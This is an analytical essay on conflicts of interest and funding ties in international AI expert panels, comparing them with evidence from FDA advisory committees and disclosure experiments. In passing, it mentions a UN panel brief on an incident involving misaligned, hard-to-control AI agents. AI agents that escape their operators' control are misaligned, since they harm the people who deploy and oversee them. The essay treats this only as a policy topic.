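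The strongest objection concerns the panel's evidence. The panel warns that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Yet Tucker and colleagues found that the panel's own claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

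These examples are weaker than they look. The panel took its chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the best-known estimates of doubling times come from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Neither is a developer, but both have had dealings with developers. For instance, OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the three benchmarks in the chart. Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark in December 2024. A score on such a test can still be accurate, but readers should know who commissioned the test.

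*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, describes a clearer case. According to flyingpenguin, the panel supported its claims about the hacking skills of Mythos, an Anthropic model, with two Anthropic web pages and a post by a partner in the programme through which Anthropic shared the model. The blog is openly hostile to the panel, but anyone can check its references. If the blog has the reference numbers right, the panel also cites the two Anthropic pages when it complains that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification.

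The panel may have had no better source, because few people outside Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos. Leaving the model out would have made the report less useful to governments. But the panel could have stated beside each claim who produced the evidence and whether anyone else had repeated the test. This is roughly what the Umeå researchers want when they ask how the panel corrects for relying on developers.

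They also complain that the panel smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They slightly misquote the panel as saying that "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which could be true even if everyone agreed on everything. Still, 40 experts from five regions can hardly have agreed on every question, and a reader of the report cannot learn which findings some of them disputed.

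The critics overstate the problem with governments when they write that neither the report nor the documents about the panel's organisation address its independence from states. Members have promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN had already stated that its own officials do not approve findings. A fairer objection is that outsiders cannot check whether the promises work, and that a promise not to take instructions does not protect against a donor who can influence the panel without giving any.

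### The critics' own interests

Dignum discloses in her article that she was a member of the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. She may want the panel to succeed, or may regret that it differs from what she had in mind. The authors' laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published this criticism of the panel, has received money from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor that has also helped to pay for the panel.

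These disclosures do not cover everything relevant. The critics suggest that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of its most prominent members. They wanted more on existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. According to the biography under the article, Dignum advises both the EU and UNESCO, so readers could suspect her priorities on the same grounds. Her advisory roles hardly matter for the complaints about donors and declarations, which anyone can check against the panel's report, but they matter more for the complaint about priorities, where readers have to rely on the critics' judgement.

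### The five proposals

Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish its method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and making decisions when members disagree. This would limit influence over the agenda, because a donor or official who wanted a brief on a pet subject would need to show that it met published criteria, and readers could ask why another subject had not. Vague criteria would achieve little, since almost any topic could qualify as having "global importance". A criterion based on the number of people affected in the past year would at least exclude some topics.

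They also want the panel to publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence people submit and its replies to outside experts. If a company sent a memo in April and a paragraph in the panel's report changed in May, readers could compare the two. Members may speak less freely, though, if their employers or governments can read what they said. Leaving names out of the summaries would reduce that problem but hide who argued for what.

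A third proposal is to print competing views when members disagree, with a statement of how confident the panel is in each. At present, a member who can't defeat a finding may still get it weakened until everyone can accept it. If he could publish a dissent instead, his colleagues could keep the stronger wording. But an industry could use dissents to make a settled question look open, as the makers of harmful products have often done with commissioned studies. Printing each dissenter's interests beside the dissent would help readers judge it.

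Under the proposal on interests and funding, the panel would publish full declarations for every member and the amount and conditions of every donation. A standing committee would handle conflicts and apply rules on recusal, and author teams would have balanced membership. The committee would take decisions about conflicts away from the co-chairs if they did not sit on it, but the critics do not settle whether they would. Recusal should also cause less trouble than on the EU panel. The UN panel adopted its report by "broad consensus", so a member who stepped aside would not automatically count as opposed.

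Finally, the critics propose that donors pay into a common fund reserved for the panel. They would also separate the scientific work from the UN office that runs the secretariat, because that office has its own policies to promote. A common fund would prevent donors from earmarking money for a particular brief, but a donor could still refuse to pay the following year. The UN could prevent that by collecting three years of funding at the start of the members' three-year term, though few governments like to commit for so long.

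According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel could adopt the proposals on method, records and dissent by itself, while those on interests, funding and the secretariat depend on member states and the UN. That division seems to give the panel too little responsibility. Members already have to disclose their interests, and nothing obvious stops them from posting the same information on the panel's website.

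### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times published Ahmed's investigation of the panel's alleged ties to donors who had financed AI companies. The panel's brief on the OpenAI incident was dated four days earlier. According to the headline, the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

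If the UN did so, its acknowledgement could mean different things. Members may have declared these interests long before, and officials may have judged them harmless. Or officials may have learned of them from a journalist, which would mean that compulsory disclosure had failed. Officials may also have conceded only that the ties looked bad. No other outlet seems to have independently confirmed the Byline Times investigation. The UN does not seem to have satisfied its critics, since eleven days later three of the Umeå researchers still counted the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main concerns.

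Ties to funders vary widely in strength. If a developer paid for the panel's meetings, it could stop paying after the panel wrote an unwelcome brief about it. None of the four donors on the panel's published list is a developer, so those donors do not pose this risk.

A foundation whose money comes from people who invested in a developer is a step further away, and Omidyar Network is at least close to this case. In ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, Omidyar Network's head, Mike Kubzansky, recalls offering Anthropic an investor who cared about the company's mission. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, quotes a disclaimer that The Guardian added to a series about AI after publication. According to the disclaimer, Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares. The UN panel's list of donors names the Omidyar Network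 Fund without such a note, though the fund may or may not be the part of the organisation that owns the shares.

Those shares could affect the panel's work only if the panel's findings were important enough to change Anthropic's value, somebody at the foundation cared about that when making grants, and the panel's staff or members sensed this and adjusted the text. Each step is possible, but all three together seem unlikely if the holding and the grant are both small. They are more plausible if either is large, and the panel could help readers judge by publishing the size of the grant.

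Foundations do not necessarily keep their investments and their policy work apart. In ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*, Kubzansky urges fellow investors to buy into AI companies and to take part in policy debates. He does so openly, and he presents both as ways to make AI better for society. But an investor who believes his money improves a company may also believe that regulators should trust that company more than its rivals.

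It is also unclear what an Anthropic shareholder would want from the panel. The brief on OpenAI embarrassed a competitor, but Anthropic would suffer too if readers concluded from it that nobody can reliably control AI agents.

A member's personal interest is separate from the panel's own funding, even when the same foundation is involved. If the foundation paid for a third of the budget of Marta's non-profit, she would have a personal reason to keep it happy, and the panel could ask her to stay out of work on companies in which the foundation invests. Recusal doesn't work for a gift to the panel itself, which the panel can only publish, dilute with other money or refuse. A headline about the panel's "ties" could refer to any of these situations, but the remedy for one would not fix the others.

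### The choice of the first brief

The panel's thematic briefs are probably easier to influence than its annual reports because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, they receive less scientific scrutiny. They are also where the panel is most likely to discuss a single company, so they could help or harm a particular developer the most.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had devoted its first brief to this incident and treated it as a problem with AI agents. They see the incident as an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight, for which the company should be liable. They argue that the panel, by concentrating on how to align and control models, shifted the blame from the people who built and deployed the system to the system itself. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel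 Erases Human Responsibility for AI* had made a similar complaint in July about the preliminary report's definition of AI, which covers what systems do but not who designs them.

The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since the panel did consider the company's role. It wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also discussed civil liability, though it stressed how hard it can be to prove what caused a loss or what counts as reasonable care. In the preliminary report, it noted that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

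The brief's emphasis on unpredictable machines rather than negligence is also weak evidence of outside influence. A developer's investors might well prefer that emphasis, but researchers who have spent years on the control of AI would sincerely choose it too, and several of them may have contributed to the brief. Publishing the reasons for choosing the topic would not prove which explanation is right, but critics could then dispute those reasons instead of relying on suspicion.

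### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on general-purpose AI, gives governments a more formal role. They nominate members of an advisory panel, while the writers, led by Bengio, decide the content. The report grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. Its second edition appeared in February 2026.

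Several of the early advisers named in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* were officials, including France's national coordinator for AI and the head of Israel's plan for AI infrastructure. A government's nominee may also come from a company, as Japan's adviser, Hiroaki Kitano, was a senior executive at Sony. Another adviser, the Indian professor Balaraman Ravindran, now sits on the UN panel. The list gives each adviser's post, and therefore their employer, but not their grants, shares or consulting work.

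Government influence was strongest in the secretariat. Britain's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat for the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The secretariat's members included Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, Bengio's institute. The secretariat thanked five British organisations for their comments. None was a company, but one was the AI Safety Institute itself, which often relies on voluntary access from developers to test frontier models. A government secretariat can therefore have its own reasons to stay on good terms with companies.

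Because the commenters were named, readers knew who had been able to influence the text, but not what they had asked for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. That would be especially useful for comments from developers. A company may usefully correct a mistake about how it tested a model, or it may ask for "serious" to be softened to "notable", and readers can tell which only if the comments are published. The UN panel has time to adopt this practice, because it left wider consultation with outside experts until after the preliminary report, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

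### Costs, and influence from governments

Such safeguards take time, and the UN panel's main advantage is speed. It produced its preliminary report within four months of its first meeting. The climate panel needs six or seven years for a full assessment and the UN-backed biodiversity panel about three, partly because experts and governments review the drafts at length. The brief on the OpenAI incident appeared about ten weeks after the event, so even a month of public comment would have delayed it considerably.

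The proposals differ greatly in cost. The UN presumably knows how much each donor gave and what each member disclosed, so it could publish both within weeks. Writing meeting summaries would take some staff time. A standing committee on conflicts and a secretariat outside the UN's digital office would cost much more, and the panel would have to raise that money. If the money came from the same four donors, the panel would depend on them more than before.

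The harder objection is that reducing company influence may increase government influence. Tucker and colleagues themselves describe line-by-line approval by governments as the climate panel's worst independence problem. Governments aren't neutral about developers. According to the same article, in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce compelled Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. A government in such a dispute would have strong views about how a scientific panel should describe the company.

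Moving the secretariat would not avoid this problem. Member states had preferred to rely on a working group of UN agencies, which would keep any one office from dominating the text. But Oweke describes those agencies as rivals that lobby governments for bigger mandates, and they include the ITU, which has a commission of technology executives.

A common fund has a similar weakness if only a few governments pay into it. The obvious way to bring in more is to use the UN's regular budget, to which every member state must contribute. But the two largest contributors to that budget are the United States, which voted against appointing the panel, and China. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

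## Do ties change what experts conclude?

If experts reached the same conclusions whoever paid them, it would matter less whether companies or governments funded a panel. The best evidence comes from medicine. Committees of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs. They vote in public, and the agency discloses at least some of their ties to drug companies. Researchers can therefore compare how members with and without ties voted on the same drug.

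### Votes on drug committees

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a financial conflict, most often consulting work or investments. Seventy-six meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. To study individual votes, the researchers left out the unanimous meetings, which can't show whether ties made a difference, and compared members of the same committee with one another.

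Members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) were 1.2 times as likely to vote for the drug as colleagues without such ties. For members with ties to the sponsor, the ratio was 0.74, which would mean they were less likely to vote for the drug, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39. Only 11 meetings had both a split vote and a member with a sponsor tie, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect of sponsor ties in either direction.

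The result for competitors is odd, because an expert who consults for a rival company should want the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company may reflect a favourable attitude to the whole industry. If the same is true in AI, ties to rival developers may not offset each other, and an expert with ties to Google might be lenient towards OpenAI's model too.

Excluding everyone with a tie would not have changed the result of any vote in the study. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters took this as proof that its conflict rules worked. Critics could point out that exclusion would have reduced the drug's margin at 31 of the 43 meetings where somebody had a tie, but that figure is partly an artefact of removing votes. If a committee backs a drug by ten votes to none, removing three members with ties cuts the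 margin to seven, even if the ties had no influence.

The FDA paid a consultancy to extend the study to 2008 and to add medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. The consultants' paper, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), also reports the margins without the unanimous votes. In the remaining votes, excluding members with ties to the sponsor reduced the product's margin at 19 meetings and increased it at 18, about what chance would produce. Members with ties to competitors still voted for the product somewhat more often than expected, 95 times rather than 82.5.

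In this larger sample, excluding members with ties changed the result at seven of the 139 meetings where somebody had a tie. Six of those changes only created or broke a deadlock. The seventh reversed a committee's nine-to-six vote in 2007 that FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, did more good than harm in young children.

Still, a close vote on an important drug can depend on members with ties. In 2005 an FDA committee considered three painkillers that could harm the heart. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the votes of members with ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting but excluded it from their analysis, because it fell outside the period they studied and the FDA did not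 class it as a meeting about a specific product. The meeting became famous because the gap was so large, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect.

### One company or several

The largest of these studies, Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), distinguished between kinds of tie. It examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial interest was in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. If members with no ties split evenly on a question, that means about 60% of members with a tie only to the sponsor would vote in its favor.

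That gap of 10 percentage points is half as large as the gap in the hypothetical EU panel vote. If 20 panel members had ties, a warranted alert would pass about 82% of the time with the smaller gap, compared with 65% with the larger one.

The effect was much stronger for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and no other company. Their odds of voting for the sponsor were almost five times as high, which means about 83% support on a question that would otherwise split members evenly. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* quotes the researcher, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, describing an increase "from 50% to 85%" for members with an advisory role or an ownership stake. The exact size is uncertain, because the published p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 1.6 to 15 times the odds.

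Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their odds of supporting the sponsor were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that these members may depend less on any single company, or may have more expertise or a more sceptical outlook to begin with.

This is only weak reassurance about outside evaluators who test models for several developers. A p-value of 0.48 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.77 to 1.75, which includes the 1.49 estimated for members with a tie only to the sponsor. The data therefore don't rule out that ties to several companies are as bad as a tie to one.

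Even if the difference is real, it applies to one person with several ties, such as an evaluator who works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It doesn't show that an expert with ties only to OpenAI and another with ties only to Google would cancel each other out. The closest evidence, the 2006 study's result for competitors, suggests they would not.

A rule that treated several ties as safer than one would also be easy to exploit. Pham-Kanter warned that a doctor with one tie might seek out others to look unbiased. An evaluator with one large contract could do the same by signing two small ones before applying to a panel.

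Drug companies also have interests in common, as AI developers do when a panel considers a rule for the whole industry. One medical panel created the diagnosis of "pre-hypertension", for people whose blood pressure is slightly raised. According to *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis each had financial ties to eight of its 11 members. All three sold drugs for high blood pressure, so they could gain from a broader definition. Nobody knows whether 11 doctors without ties would have chosen a different definition.

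### Waivers, and the experts who never voted

The law that bars American advisers from matters affecting their own finances also covers the finances of their spouses and children. The FDA can waive this rule for an adviser whose expertise it needs, or whose financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The agency must publish the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, along with its reasons and the type and size of the interest.

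GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a conflict-of-interest waiver from January 2025. An advisory committee was to discuss an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc, and one member owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA decided that it needed the member's expertise and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

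Such waivers are now rare. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to 17 meetings of its opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. Its conflict-of-interest reviews led to 15 recusals and this one waiver. The agency also let members take part seven times despite an "appearance issue", its term for a perceived conflict. It doesn't publish these decisions. Since 2019, when it withdrew guidance that set out a ten-step test, it hasn't publicly explained how it identifies financial conflicts.

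The voting studies include only people whom the FDA allowed to vote, and those with the worst conflicts had probably already been excluded. Peter Lurie, who led the 2006 study and later worked at the FDA, believes the agency has recused more members for conflicts than it has granted waivers. He compares judging the system by the members with waivers to judging a sieve by what slipped through (Lurie 2024, *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*). A weak effect among those who voted may mean that ties do little harm, or that the FDA kept out the people with harmful ties.

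Appearance issues are closer to the ties that concern AI panels, since they can include an interest that ended more than a year earlier, which will eventually be true of Ines's contract. Lurie and his FDA colleagues found no association between such issues and votes at meetings from 2008 to 2014. He calls the result reassuring but admits the study had little statistical power.

Financial ties are more clearly linked to the positions of people the FDA doesn't screen. Its committees also hear from members of the public, and drug companies often pay for these speakers' travel or fund their organisations. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on whether ties are linked to committee members' votes, but found that public speakers with ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in a product's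 favour.

Much of that gap probably comes from selection, because companies buy plane tickets for patients their drugs have helped. Those patients formed their opinions before the company paid, but either way the committee hears from more satisfied patients than it otherwise would. If an AI panel wants to hear from experts with ties to developers, it should choose those witnesses itself and not let developers propose them.

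### Research that companies pay for

Panels also depend on published research, and medicine has much more evidence about how funding affects studies than about how it affects committees. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, a network known for systematic reviews in medicine. They combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

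More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with mixed funding.

These figures don't prove that money distorted anyone's judgement. A company that pays for a large trial has usually seen promising results in smaller ones, so its trials should succeed more often than a university's speculative trials. Lundh and colleagues found that industry trials were no worse on standard checks of method and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment.

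A company can still favour its product through its choice of what to test. It may compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, and get an accurate result that misleads doctors. In 2006, Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. About 90% of the industry-funded trials favoured the sponsor's drug. Rival drugs can't all be better than one another, so good judgement about which drugs to test can't explain this pattern.

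Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored trials than in other trials. This matters for panels because their members spend much of their time interpreting other people's results.

### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure is supposed to let an audience discount advice from people with ties. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. One student, the estimator, saw a jar briefly from a distance and had to guess how much money it held. Another, the adviser, could examine the jar closely and gave the estimator a suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high. The researchers told some estimators about this conflict but not others.

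Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 among estimators who didn't know their adviser had a conflict. Estimators earned less and advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed.

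Cain and colleagues gave two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. An adviser may feel morally free to push harder once the estimator has been warned. He may also expect the estimator to discount his advice, and inflate it to compensate. In a panel meeting, an expert who has just declared a contract with a developer might likewise defend that developer more freely than if she had not declared it.

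Later experiments suggest when disclosure is likely to help. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. That favours a panel on which members without ties assess the evidence themselves, at least if they write their assessments before hearing from colleagues with ties. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest often refused it if they would have to disclose it. An expert who knows that the Commission will publish her declaration may similarly turn down a developer's contract.

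Reputation also matters outside the laboratory, since panel members have to work with the same colleagues again. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a similar experiment with coin jars. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But EU panel members don't compete for clients, because the AI Office can't easily consult another panel.

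In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt many of the encouraging results about disclosure. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A biased expert on a real panel usually believes what she tells her colleagues, and they may know and like her. After a disclosure, some people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, perhaps because ignoring it would look like an accusation.

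The coin-jar experiment is a harsh test because the estimators had little to go on except the advice, while panel members can read the test reports themselves. It is most relevant where they can't, such as when only the three drafters of an EU opinion may see a developer's confidential documents.

### Company money in AI research

Most of the figures on AI are counts of ties. In 2021 Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for academics, but it did not test whether the funded professors reached different conclusions from their colleagues.

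Such counts help find ties that the official forms miss. In medicine, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) counted how many such representatives on FDA committees were active in advocacy groups with drug company money. Their tie, like Marta's, runs through a non-profit. But a professor with a Google grant may judge Google's models exactly as she would have without it.

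A comparison of what companies and universities study comes closer to showing an effect. In 2025 Strauss and colleagues analysed 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from leading developers and universities. They found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems after release, such as bias. This resembles the choice of what to test in medicine, and it could affect a panel even if none of its members had a conflict to declare. However, the finding concerns companies' own staff, so it can't show how a grant affects an independent professor. Developers may also study testing because they are best placed to do it.

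The dispute over OpenAI's funding of an Epoch AI benchmark doesn't show whether ties change what experts conclude either, since a funder's secrecy about a test is not evidence that anyone scored it wrongly.

Comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI researchers would run into the same problem as the study of FDA advisory boards. A researcher who already thinks a developer behaves responsibly is more likely to be offered its money and to accept it. The best evidence would come from tracking the same researchers' conclusions before and after their first grant from a developer.

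### What follows for the four positions

The FDA studies give some support to declaring and managing ties, because members who had passed the agency's screening seldom changed a committee's decision. But the FDA checks members' interests before each meeting against tests set out in law, while the AI Office has much more discretion and no comparable record. The disclosure experiments are a reason not to rely on published forms alone, but they are not evidence against recusal.

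Supporters of exclusion can point to the large effects found for advisory board seats and ownership stakes. These effects make the EU's choice of bans look questionable. Its ban on contracts would normally cover a paid seat on a developer's advisory board, but it doesn't cover shares, which are among the ties most strongly linked to favourable votes at the FDA. A ban on holding shares in developers would have little downside, since members can sell them without losing any expertise. The evidence for banning everyone who has ever had a research grant is much weaker.

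Zenner's view that research grants and testing contracts need not disqualify an expert fits Kanter's finding that members who did research for several competitors voted like other members. Outcomes rarely changed, which also suggests that a committee can include a few members with ties without affecting its decisions. The studies don't support the stronger idea that a committee can balance one company's associates against another's. The Cochrane review mostly supports protecting a panel's evidence as well as its membership, because it concerns the studies that every member reads.

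Medicine is a reasonable comparison, but it may understate the problem in AI. FDA committees usually judge a drug on trials for which researchers chose the measures of success in advance. An AI panel has to interpret incidents and tests that have no agreed pass mark, so an expert's sympathies can influence the conclusion more. There are also far fewer frontier developers than drug companies, so a researcher who loses access to one company's models can't easily find a substitute.

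Another difference is that FDA committee members mainly discuss and vote, while agency staff and the company prepare the documents. EU panel members write the opinions themselves, so a study of votes would miss a rapporteur who persuaded everyone with a slanted draft. But an FDA vote can affect whether a company may sell a product, whereas a qualified alert only leads the AI Office to look into a model. Developers may therefore have less reason to court the experts who issue it.

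The voting studies also don't show who was right. If committee members who sit on a company's advisory board supported its drug because they knew the data better, their votes would differ from their colleagues', but excluding them would make the committee's advice worse.

### How to test an AI panel

The AI Office could test whether ties affect its panel's conclusions by giving all 60 members the same case files, each with the test results for one model. Only half of the members, chosen at random, would see the developer's name. Before any discussion, each member would privately record whether the evidence justified an alert. If members with ties to the developer were more lenient than the others only when they saw the name, the likely reason would be loyalty or self-interest. If they were equally lenient without it, the reason would more probably be their general outlook or their knowledge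 of the subject.

Some experts would recognise a model from its results, so the files would need careful editing. If the files also included older models whose dangers are now better understood, researchers could check whether members with ties made more mistakes, as well as whether they disagreed with their colleagues.

The study would need about 15 files to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between tied and untied members, assuming that 20 members have ties, judgements are independent and opinion is fairly evenly divided. If only five members had a tie to the developer in question, it would need about 44 files, and still more to measure the effect of hiding the developer's name. The panel will probably not vote on that many real alerts during its two-year term, so the files would have to be exercises. Members may judge an exercise more fairly than a real case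 that could lose them a contract.

Researchers could also study the panel's real work if the panel recorded each member's first assessment and final vote and kept them with the declarations. The panel could keep these records confidential while members serve and release them to researchers afterwards. The Commission would also have to save the declarations, which currently go offline when a member leaves.

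## Can a panel find enough expertise without industry ties?

A panel loses little by excluding an expert with industry ties if someone equally good without ties can replace her. Zenner doubts that this is usually possible, because the best minds in AI often have links to industry. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called advanced expertise on AI risks "generally scarce globally". ICCL expected no difficulty, because European governments already fund the best academics.

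All three may be right, because they have different experts in mind. ICCL wrote about academics in general. Zenner wants people with first-hand knowledge of what frontier models can do, and complains that Europe's earlier expert groups contained only AI generalists. A panel can recruit statisticians, lawyers and virologists without a developer's help, but almost everyone who has tested a frontier model before its release did so with the developer's permission.

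A study that ICCL cites in a footnote weakens ICCL's case. Abdalla and Abdalla found that money from large technology companies was common among AI researchers at leading North American universities. European academics may depend on companies less, but a professor on a public salary can still accept a company's grant.

### What applicant numbers show

The UN panel had 65 candidates for each of its 40 seats. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. Hundreds of people applied for the EU panel's 60 seats, and Zenner considers them a strong pool.

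These totals are weak evidence of expertise. The UN panel covers AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in general, so many good candidates didn't need to know how to test a frontier model. The EU's call ruled out anyone who had a contract with a provider, so some of the most experienced testers probably never applied.

Suppose that 600 people applied to the EU panel and that 60 of them had tested a frontier model before its release. If three-quarters of those 60 had a current or recent tie to a developer, only 15 untied testers would be left, before officials considered their nationality or whether they were any good. Another 2,000 applications from people who had never tested such a model would make the competition look much fiercer without adding a single tester. (These numbers are invented.)

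The UN appointed several employees of AI companies although it had many other candidates. It may have found nobody as good outside AI companies, or wanted people from industry on the panel. The number of candidates is consistent with both explanations.

The European Commission could provide better evidence, because it has the applications and declarations of interests. It could publish how many applicants met the criteria in each of the eight areas of expertise, and how many of those it rejected because of a tie. If, for example, it rejected ten qualified specialists in protecting model weights and could appoint only two, excluding people with ties significantly reduced the panel's expertise in that field. ICCL's optimism would look more reasonable if the Commission had rejected none, though the figures would leave out people who read the call and didn't apply.

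National quotas shrink the pool further. The 27 EU member states and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway each get one seat, which takes up 30 of the 60. The four-fifths rule reserves another 18 for nationals of the same countries, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else, including Americans and Britons. Zenner would rather have ignored nationality and looked for world-renowned researchers. The Future of Life Institute accepted one seat per country for balance, but wanted some of the remaining seats to go to experts from elsewhere because expertise is scarce.

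The quotas are less restrictive than they look, because they apply to an expert's nationality, not their employer. A French citizen who tests models in San Francisco counts as French. The quotas matter most when combined with a ban on industry ties. If a small country has only three citizens who know frontier models well, and all three have worked for developers, the Commission can use its exception and give the seat to another country, or appoint someone who knows less.

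### What outside testers need from developers

Academics can learn a good deal about a released model without asking its developer for anything. They can study it through an ordinary account, and if its weights are open, they can download and run it, which allows closer study. But a panel may also need to know how a model behaved before the developer added safeguards, what the developer's internal tests found, or how its staff responded to a warning, and only the developer can give outsiders that information.

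Developers therefore choose who gets this experience. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of areas including autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers that developers may engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. That could be a sensible way to organise testing, but it also lets a company avoid scrutiny of a particular question by not asking anyone to examine it.

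Computing credits give developers another form of control over testers. In 2026 an attacker stole a key belonging to the evaluator METR and spent three weeks using credits that a developer had given METR. The stolen credits would have cost about $600,000, according to METR (2026), which failed to notice the theft partly because its own experiments use so many credits. Few university groups could pay such bills. Developers also set rate limits, which determine how fast a tester can work, so a developer can make a two-week test much less thorough without refusing any request.

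OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties this compensation to what they find, according to a summary of its terms by the marketing site Stan Ventures. Future contracts are less certain, because new models appear every few months and a developer can drop a critical tester without giving a reason.

Confidentiality agreements can limit which interests a tester may declare to a panel. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about METR's work on an unreleased model, including which developer it is working with. A METR employee on a public panel could be unable to declare a current project, and might not know about a colleague's project that is relevant to the panel's work.

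Developers usually see a draft of a report before publication. This is reasonable, since the report could reveal trade secrets or explain how to get around a safeguard. But the review also lets developers argue about wording with experts who hope to work with them again.

Hands-on testing may still be worth less than Zenner assumes. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluations, calls the testing of multi-agent systems "a mess". A good statistician can often judge from a full report whether a test's method supports its conclusion, without having run the test. This favours ICCL's position, provided the panel gets the full report.

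### Four policies on money and access

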